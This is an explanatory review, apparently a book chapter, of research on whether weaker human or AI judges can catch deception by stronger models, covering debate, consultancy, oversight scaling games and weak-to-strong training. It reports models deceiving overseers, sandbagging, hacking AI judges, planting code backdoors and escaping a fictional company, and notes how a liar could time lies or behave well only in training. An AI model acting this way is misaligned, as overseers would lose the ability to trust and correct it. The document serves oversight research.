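Suppose two people falsely claim to have had dinner together, and a detective asks each of them about five details they didn't prepare. If each detail has four equally likely answers and they improvise independently, they agree on all five with probability 1/4⁵, or about 0.1%. Two copies of a model tend to improvise the same answers because they had the same training. If they agree on each detail 90% of the time, they agree on all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To agree on a detail 90% of the time, each copy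 only has to give their shared most common answer about 95% of the time.

Suppose also that honest pairs match on all five details 90% of the time, and that each pair is equally likely to be honest or lying before we compare their answers. If all five details match, the two people are 99.9% likely to be telling the truth, but the two copies are only about 60% likely to be.

Questioning more copies would catch more invented stories, but it would also reject more true ones. Ten lying copies that each give the most likely answer 95% of the time would agree on all five details only about 8% of the time. But ten honest copies that each answer correctly 99% of the time would agree on all five only about 60% of the time, so an interrogator who required full agreement would reject about 40% of true accounts. Adding copies doesn't help at all if the model always gives its most likely answer, because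 every copy will tell the same invented story. In the theory of interactive proofs, separating the provers gives a guarantee only because the questions are structured to expose false claims.

Asking the same question many times is more useful when a model occasionally gives a true answer, as the censored Chinese models did. If this happens once in 100 answers, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one true answer, while 500 attempts have more than a 99% chance. The interrogator would then have contradictory answers and not know which to believe. Taking the majority answer, as Cohen and colleagues did with their three examinations, would usually select the lie here, because the model gives it 99 times out of 100.

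Comparing a model's answers with those of a different model is usually a better check than comparing them with those of another copy. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen always repeated its mistake. Adding signals from inside a second model also improved their error detectors, and even a small second model helped a little. Two models can still agree on something false if both learned it from the same source, or if both give the answer people expect, like the human simulator that describes a fake diamond as real.

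### What failing or passing a check means

When two answers seem to conflict, the interrogator first has to make sure that the questions meant the same thing and that the facts hadn't changed in between. If the answers really do conflict, the interrogator can stop relying on the set as a whole, but still can't tell from the contradiction which answer is false or whether anyone lied. The consistency rule in Masip and colleagues' first study would have classed 29% of the innocent students as liars. A contradiction is most useful for deciding which point to check against outside evidence.

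Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence of honesty when liars are good at staying consistent. Suppose honest models pass 95% of the time, and that honesty and lying are equally likely beforehand. A pass makes honesty about 95% likely if liars stay consistent as rarely as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 did, but only about 58% likely if they do so as often as o1 did. An interrogator who doesn't know how good the liar is can't tell which figure applies.

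## Does an opponent help a weaker judge find the truth?

Someone who knows the facts can contradict a false story even when the story is consistent. Researchers on debate therefore add an opponent who knows as much as the first expert and gains by exposing a false claim. Since 2022 they have tested the idea on people and on language models, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one expert. Early results were discouraging. Later ones were better, but they depend heavily on what the opponent can show the judge.

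### Arguments about a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test that several later experiments also used. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both supported by quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story before choosing between the two answers.

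In three groups of questions, the quotations without the arguments raised judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the story alone. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody answered them, and found no sign that debate helped even with rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, writers added a rebuttal to each argument and judges had up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 75% of the time and wrong 17%. The difference could be due to chance.

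### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. They saw only short extracts that the experts revealed, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the human experts were student debaters at New York University, and they took turns as judges. Judges could comment and ask questions after each round, and they decided when to stop. In consultancy, a single expert argued for an answer chosen at random, so half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer.

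| Judge's accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

With human experts, debate did better than consultancy by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a lying consultant, evidence that an opponent who had read the story could have quoted.

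GPT-4 made a poor opponent. It quoted less than the human experts did and often reused its quotations. It was also a poor liar, since judges caught it in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended a wrong answer.

A few months later, better models reversed that result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that scored highest for persuasiveness in a separate step. The judges again could not see the story, and the software marked genuine quotations.

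| Judge's accuracy | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full access to the story | 92.5% | 89% |

The figure for people with full access comes from an earlier study. For model judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no help and reading the story, and consultancy closed about 13%. People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded debate verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% sure, 65% of the questions remained, and judges got 94% of them right.

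Khan and colleagues warn that these results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a plot that made it correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Milgrom and Roberts' result about rival informants also requires evidence that the listener can verify.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments in 2024 to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) add in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate was little better than asking the judge directly when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. It could lower accuracy if the judge was the same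 model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

Up to 2024, the gains from debate were clearest when debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. That fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped on their own. Debate may have helped in those experiments mostly by getting both sides to show the judge the relevant passages.

### Lying advisers at the chessboard

In chess, nothing is hidden. Everyone sees the same board, and the stronger player's only advantage is in understanding it.

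*Deception Chess* describes an informal game that a forum user called Zane organised in 2023. Alex, a fairly weak player, took advice from three stronger players while playing a computer. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but at the end he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to earn Alex's trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that he never got the chance. At one point he made up a danger to Alex's queen to steer him away from a move that the honest adviser supported. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie may have kept Alex from losing.

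Alex said he judged the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. This approach worked because he could recognise a good move that he would not have found himself, but it also led him to reject a strong move from the honest adviser because it looked like a trap. A near-beginner took Alex's place in a second game and lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice even though the honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder.

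A related post, *AI debate*, asked readers to judge a written debate about which of two moves was better. Three players who posted answers, one of them rated 2100, all chose the worse move, though it was not much worse. One first sided with the honest debater but switched because that debater's main argument ran to more moves than the player could follow. These are only a few games and posts, but they show how an honest expert can lose when the truth takes a long explanation. Quoting the evidence would not have settled the matter, because the judge could already see it.

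### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which judges might already have an opinion to give up, as they would not with an unfamiliar story. Their 507 participants judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported early research.

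Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after the argument.

| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
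| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Only the rise in the top row is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

Comparing the 16-point gain with the 2.5-point loss probably overstates the benefit of an opponent. Judging from the percentages, 92 people read a debate on their own question and 80 read a consultancy. With groups that small, a final difference of 9 points could easily be chance. The debate group also started unusually low, so its accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% even if people were only guessing both times. However, the three other groups that read debates started near 50% and finished between 54% and 63%, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 16 points.

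It also left people wrong about 40% of the time, far more often than the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment. These participants had no verified quotations and could only weigh two well-written accounts. Confident answers were again more accurate. People were at least 85% sure of about 28% of their answers, and 75% of those were right.

### Juries

Several judges can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants' answers and took majority votes, which were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident voters, the figure after the debate was 65%. These results are close to what we would expect if three people were each right 61% of the time and made independent errors, since their majority would then be right about 66% of the time.

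Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. Voting also takes less effort than discussion, because the jurors don't have to meet.

Juries of language models were less useful. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them told to start from a false belief, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% after the judges discussed the debate. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, it rose from 58% to 64%. The identical judges tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In three-judge panels of this kind, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. The mixed panels also played characters with different backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

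### Model judges

Results for single model judges ranged from a useful gain to a collapse. These are the figures for judges with no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

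Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be misled by one. Gemma, a very small model, ended up no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a false belief to start from. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its mind may only have been following the first instruction.

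### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues tested whether an opponent can help a judge who already has all the evidence, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, proposed a solution to each problem and defended it. In debate, a critic then argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model, the judge, received the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct.

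The researchers scored these judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight, however many there are of each. Plain accuracy would overrate a judge that approves every solution. If 74% of the solutions are correct, that judge's accuracy is 74%, but its macro-F1 is only about 43%.

Macro-F1 was about 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of their answers.

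| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
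| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was no better, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. The judges in those two pairs also checked less often once a critic was present, and tended to report the critic's disagreement without testing the objection themselves. Useful objections gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail.

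Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, they accepted them 7 to 10 points less often than in consultancy, and they rejected correct solutions about as often.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs is a small sample. In both pairs that failed, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less often, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, and both pairs that worked on the puzzles succeeded.

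A bigger limitation for an interrogator who fears lies is that nobody told these models to deceive. Proposers defended solutions they had produced themselves, and critics were free to agree. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict instead with almost no loss in performance. The judge is needed only if the critic might lie, and the experiment didn't test that.

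### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that debate's lead over consultancy comes from experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Real advisers are usually honest more often than that. This matters because judges made more mistakes with lying consultants than with honest ones in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Judges believed lying human consultants 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges disbelieved about 12% of the honest ones.

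| Who advises the judge | How often the judge is wrong |
|---|---|
| A lying consultant | 40% |
| An honest consultant | About 12% |
| Two debaters | 16% |

On these figures, consultancy would match debate if about 86% of consultants were honest, and beat it if more were. That assumes judges would stay equally suspicious, but they would probably become less so and believe more of the remaining lies. The fair comparison depends on the interrogator's problem. An interrogator who wants the most right answers from a mostly honest adviser may not need an opponent. If the aim is to guard against a liar, the relevant comparison is 40% with 16%, which strongly favors debate.

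In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a different baseline called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge AI advice, uses this baseline. Elasky and colleagues also used it, so forcing the consultant to lie can't explain the gains in their three successful pairs.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether the opponents need to respond to each other. It compared debate with a version in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers but never reply to each other. The experiments used stories hidden from the judge and models trained for each role.

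| Judge's accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two opposed consultants, no replies | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones, where the rest may have come from the exchange between the debaters. But the second consultant has to contribute something new. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that adding an independent consultant did not close the gap to debate when that consultant was not asked to check the solution.

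Forcing experts to disagree also keeps the judge from learning whether they would have agreed, which can be informative. Suppose two experts answer a yes/no question independently and each is right 90% of the time. They agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they are right about 99% of the time. If the rules make them take opposite sides, a judge who can't follow their arguments is right only half the time.

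*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that when the judge is much weaker than the experts, letting the experts settle their disagreements gives the judge better answers than debate does. The result holds if both experts are reasonably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. An interrogator facing possible liars can't assume that they are calibrated, and two colluding liars would agree on everything.

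### What do questions and rebuttals add?

In most of these experiments, questions from the judge and extra rounds of argument made surprisingly little difference. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who could question the debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as people who only read the finished debate. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges did as well after one round as after two. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement, and in the three successful pairs 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. One independent objection may therefore be enough when the judge can check it.

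The experience of one reader of *AI debate* shows why a weak judge's questions may not help. The reader questioned an honest adviser and a deceptive one about a chess position, and even bluffed about ignoring both. The reader ended up 75% confident in the liar and played a move that turned a winning position into a losing one. The reader had asked about the replies to the move that came to mind, but the move lost to a reply that had seemed harmless. The honest adviser could have pointed this out, but the rules let it answer only the reader's questions, not respond to the other adviser's claims.

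There is some evidence that judges make mistakes by stopping too early. Michael and colleagues found that a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could reply. A clever liar would exploit this by saving its best lie for when the judge is about to stop. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in these cases.

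None of these experiments used rebuttals the way the theoretical protocols do. In the dispute over 1,024 invoices, each reply halved the area of disagreement until the judge had one invoice to read. In the experiments, the judges read whole transcripts and formed an overall impression, and nothing forced the debaters to narrow the dispute. The weak effect of rebuttals is therefore poor evidence of how well the theoretical protocols would work.

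### Separating a gap in knowledge from a gap in reasoning

So far, an opponent has helped most reliably when it had information the judge lacked and could present it in a form the judge could check. In the hidden-story experiments this was a genuine quotation, and in the programming problems it was an input that broke the program. The judge also had to check it. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment are a partial exception, since they improved without verified evidence, but they remained wrong much more often.

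These experiments differ in too many ways to show whether debate makes up for missing knowledge, weaker reasoning or both. Khan and colleagues studied judges who lacked the story but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues studied weaker judges who could see everything, but they used different tasks and honest critics. A cleaner experiment would put the same questions, about the same invented case file, to four kinds of judge:

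| | Reasons as well as the debaters | Reasons less well |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the file | Gap in knowledge only | Both gaps |
| Can read the whole file | No gap | Gap in reasoning only |

The file would have to be new, so that it was in no model's training data, and the questions would have to require several steps of inference. Each judge would answer some questions alone, some with relevant quotations, some after a consultancy and some after a debate. If debate helps only by supplying evidence, quotations alone should help as much, and a weak judge who has read the whole file should gain nothing from an opponent. If debate also makes up for weak reasoning, that judge should do better with an opponent, and by more than quotations can explain. The researchers would need to adjust the difficulty so that the judges start from similar scores, because a judge who is already right 93% of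 the time has little room to improve.

They should also have the critic lie in half of the debates by attacking solutions it knows are correct. A judge who checks each objection should be able to dismiss many of the false ones, while a judge who has learned to adopt the critic's verdict would reject correct solutions along with wrong ones.

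## How fast does reliability fall as the gap grows?

An experiment like that would compare only two levels of reasoning ability. To see how quickly a method fails, researchers have to vary the gap in many small steps while keeping the task the same. Language models come in many strengths, so most of these studies use a weaker model in place of the human interrogator.

### Overseers and deceivers on one scale

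*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) borrows the Elo rating system from chess, which turns a difference in points into a chance of winning. A player who is d points behind wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). Equal players each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues set up four games between an overseer and a deceiver. They paired 14 models with one another in both roles, so each model earned separate overseer and deceiver ratings in each game. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena means people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

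They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once models play perfectly. A counting game fitted this pattern. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can beat any opponent, however intelligent, by taking one token and then answering every move so that the two moves add up to five. A sound proof similarly protects a weak verifier from being deceived by a more intelligent prover.

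None of the four oversight games has such a simple solution:

| Game | What the deceiver tries to do | Who gains more skill as models get stronger | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge who can't see the source text | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Deceiver | 10.0% |
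| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

These estimates already include intermediate overseers wherever they raise the chance of success. The figure for debate looks best only because a judge guessing at random is right half the time, and at this gap the judge is only slightly more accurate than that.

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than deceivers did. This helps a developer who can replace an old overseer with a better model, but a human interrogator doesn't improve with each new generation of AI. How fast reliability falls for a fixed interrogator depends on how much deceivers improve. In debate and Wargames, deceivers' skill hardly depended on their general rating, so the low success rate in Wargames is mostly due to the overseer's weakness. In debate, this is because stronger debaters also make a better case for the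 true answer.

In Backdoor Code, deceivers improved quickly as models got stronger, while overseers barely improved. Stronger deceivers won more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, and the overseer won by default when the deceiver failed to. Stronger deceivers were no better at hiding a working backdoor, so the game looks worse for overseers than it is.

The success rates are also extrapolations. The 10% estimate comes from extending the fitted lines to models stronger than those tested. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the widest gap in the experiment was 274 points. Even the strongest deceivers won little more than half of their Backdoor Code games against the weakest overseers. All the deceivers had also been told to deceive, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

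### Why several small steps may beat one leap

Suppose a manager trusts a weak model and uses it to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, the manager uses it to check the next, and so on. Each model is only slightly weaker than the one it checks, but every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

The formula Engels and colleagues use shows how these two effects work against each other. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The model being checked is 800 points stronger than the first overseer.

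| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. With more steps, each check becomes a little safer, but not enough to make up for the extra chances to fail. If the game favoured the overseer by 800 points, the best chain would succeed about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step.

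If the game favours neither side, even the smallest step fails about half the time, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step across the whole gap is then the best choice. A chain of smaller steps therefore can't make a method reliable if it doesn't already work well between equals.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that passing one check makes a model a trustworthy overseer for the next. But a liar that passes the second check would carry out the third, and could deliberately approve another liar. A blind spot shared by all the models could make every step fail.

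If a single failure is irreversible, repeated use increases the overall risk. A chain that fails 5% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 uses.

### Judges who are too weak for a debate

A judge can also be too weak to follow a debate at all. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* presents a theorem that favours cooperation when the judge is much weaker than the experts. It tested that prediction on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models had disagreed and one was right.

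In the debates, each expert had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative format, the experts looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. The study varied the strength of the judge for one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with debate, cooperation raised accuracy by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger tiers of judges.

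That reversal rests on one pair of experts and three judge models. It is plausible, though, because a judge learns from the experts' attacks on each other only if it can follow the argument, and otherwise may as well guess. Across all the tests with weak judges, debate led to the right answer 49.2% of the time and cooperation 62.1%.

Cooperation helped mainly because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, which left the judge almost nothing to decide. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weak judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Someone who knew which expert was better and always believed it would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were.

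The method's insensitivity to the judge's ability should worry an interrogator who suspects a lie, because the study assumes that the experts are honest. Two liars who agreed on the same false answer would almost certainly have convinced this judge.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

The weaker party can also try to train the stronger one to answer well. The training labels will contain mistakes, but the stronger party may learn what the weaker one meant to teach without learning the mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

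Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard test. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. The share of the gap recovered is:

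(result − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half of the gap. EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would recover none of the gap. The human simulator in the diamond vault example is such a student, because it reproduces whatever its human teachers would believe.

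Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. On language tasks, ordinary training typically recovered about half of the gap. Training that also encouraged the student to make confident predictions recovered nearly 80%. Results were much poorer at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what a human overseer has to judge.

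A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the two models' knowledge as complementary, meaning that each knows things the other doesn't. For example, a student that is right 60% of the time might learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75%.

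In some tests, students trained with later methods have been almost as accurate as students trained on correct answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels the network rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, the teacher was right 52.6% of the time. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 87.1% after training on the selected labels, compared with 87.0% after training on correct answers.

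By the standard formula, that student recovered 100% of the gap. But it had scored 79.4% before this training, which is already 78% of the gap by the same formula. A high share can therefore reflect the student's prior ability more than the quality of the supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the student's score before this training. On that measure, the student recovered 87% of the possible improvement when trained on unfiltered labels and 101% when trained on the selected ones.

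They also tested a chain of teachers on chess puzzles. The smallest model solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. The largest model solved 44.1% when the smallest taught it directly with filtered labels. It solved 48.2% when each model in a series taught the next larger one, which was also better than the 46.1% it reached when the second-largest model taught it directly. Training on the correct moves gave only 40.0%, mostly because the filter had picked puzzles that were more useful to learn from.

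So several small steps can work better than one large one in practice as well as in theory, at least with cooperative models. But the filter has to learn from questions with known answers, and it worked less well on a different type of task, so an interrogator couldn't train one without correct answers to similar questions.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test about which chatbot replies people prefer. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

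This result is stronger evidence about automated research than about supervision across a large gap. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a scoring system that held the correct answers, which nobody has for questions beyond human ability. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and not on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

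None of these students had a reason to mislead its teacher, so the results show that imperfect labels can bring out knowledge that a model isn't trying to hide. A liar may also learn which answers the interrogator can check and answer honestly only on those. Burns and colleagues add that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than their students imitated a small model's, because future models will have learned so much about people.

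### When the stronger model has another goal

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave the student a second goal that conflicted with the teacher's. The teacher taught it to recognise which of two replies was less harmful. In one version, the student also received a reward for favouring harmful replies. In a more realistic version, it also learned from examples of helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

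The second goal caused new mistakes. Yang and colleagues define the deception score as the share of these mistakes made in cases where a strong model trained on correct answers was confident and the teacher was not. A teacher would find mistakes in such cases the hardest to notice. If the second goal adds 100 mistakes and 50 of them are in such cases, the score is 0.5.

In the first set of experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest model was the teacher. They rose as the student became stronger and fell as the teacher became stronger. Part of this is automatic, since a stronger student knows more things that the teacher doesn't. But in the case Yang and colleagues examined most closely, the score grew faster than the amount that only the student knew, so they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

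A simpler explanation may be enough, one that doesn't require the student to know what its teacher knows or to intend anything. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels give the student weak or mistaken guidance, so a competing goal has the most influence there. Yang and colleagues used only labels that were correct and confident, and this did not reduce the score, as one would expect if the student had no guidance in the remaining areas.

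This is a practical problem under either explanation, because the mistakes are concentrated where the overseer can't see them, and increasingly so as the gap grows. Placing a model of intermediate strength between teacher and student consistently lowered the score but only partly solved the problem. The main experiments used small models, with at most seven billion parameters.

More recently, *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do poorly on purpose in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to undo this with supervisors too weak to check the work fully. One method trained the model to imitate example answers, and the other rewarded it for answers the supervisor approved.

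Ryd and colleagues found that combining imitation with rewards reliably restored the models' performance. Rewards alone almost always taught the models to exploit the supervisor's errors, while imitation alone failed to bring out their full ability when the supervisor was much weaker.

Even the combination could fail, largely regardless of the size of the gap, if a model could tell training from real use. It could then perform well in training and resume underperforming afterwards. The Decoder, a technology news site, also notes that the tasks were short and that a model taught to underperform may hide its ability less deeply than one that learned to do so by itself.

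### Can anyone extend the curves?

A curve fitted to today's models can give a reasonable estimate for a slightly larger gap on the same task. It is much less informative about a large gap, partly because the Elo formula assumes a smooth decline and can't show a sudden collapse, whatever the data. In the example with a 400-point advantage for the overseer, a single check succeeds 76% of the time at a gap of 200 points, 50% at 400, 9% at 800 and 1% at 1,200.

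Sceptics expect reliability to collapse suddenly once the smarter agent passes some threshold of ability. For example, a method might work equally well against every model that can't predict the interrogator's checks, then fail against the first one that can. Researchers couldn't foresee that failure from measurements on the weaker models. The ability to tell training from real use could be another such threshold.

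The curve could also level off in the overseer's favour, as it does in the counting game once a player learns the winning trick. Engels and colleagues used whichever curve, straight or levelling, fitted their data best, but a good fit can't show whether the curve bends beyond the strongest model tested.

A single rating of general ability also leaves out differences between tasks. In experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, Claude Haiku's approval of Claude Sonnet's answers was informative on one set of questions but not on a harder set, although the models' general ratings were the same in both cases. To predict reliability, a developer therefore has to measure the gap on the task itself.

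In a sound proof protocol such as sumcheck, the limit on a liar's chance of success is the same at any gap, so we don't need to extrapolate from small gaps to large ones.

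## What happens when the smarter agent is rewarded for convincing the judge?

Practice can make a liar much better at convincing a judge who decides by opinion, though it doesn't help the liar pass sumcheck. AI developers provide that practice when they train a model by reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times, a judge gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more common.

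Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, but accepts 99% of answers that end with "I have checked this result twice", whether they are right or wrong. If only one answer in 1,000 ends this way before training, the quirk barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. But if the model is then trained with one point for each accepted answer, answers with that sentence earn 0.99 points on average, while correct answers without it earn 0.90. The model learns to add the sentence every time, and the judge approves almost everything. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors, rather than by being right, is called judge hacking.

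A judge's accuracy with untrained models therefore can't show how accurate it will stay once models are trained to convince it. Training a model on its own grades has a similar problem. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such training fails because a model can't reliably tell whether an answer it is shown is correct.

### One model and one judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that judge hacking developed during reinforcement learning from an AI judge's feedback (RLAIF). The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called Alice, to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

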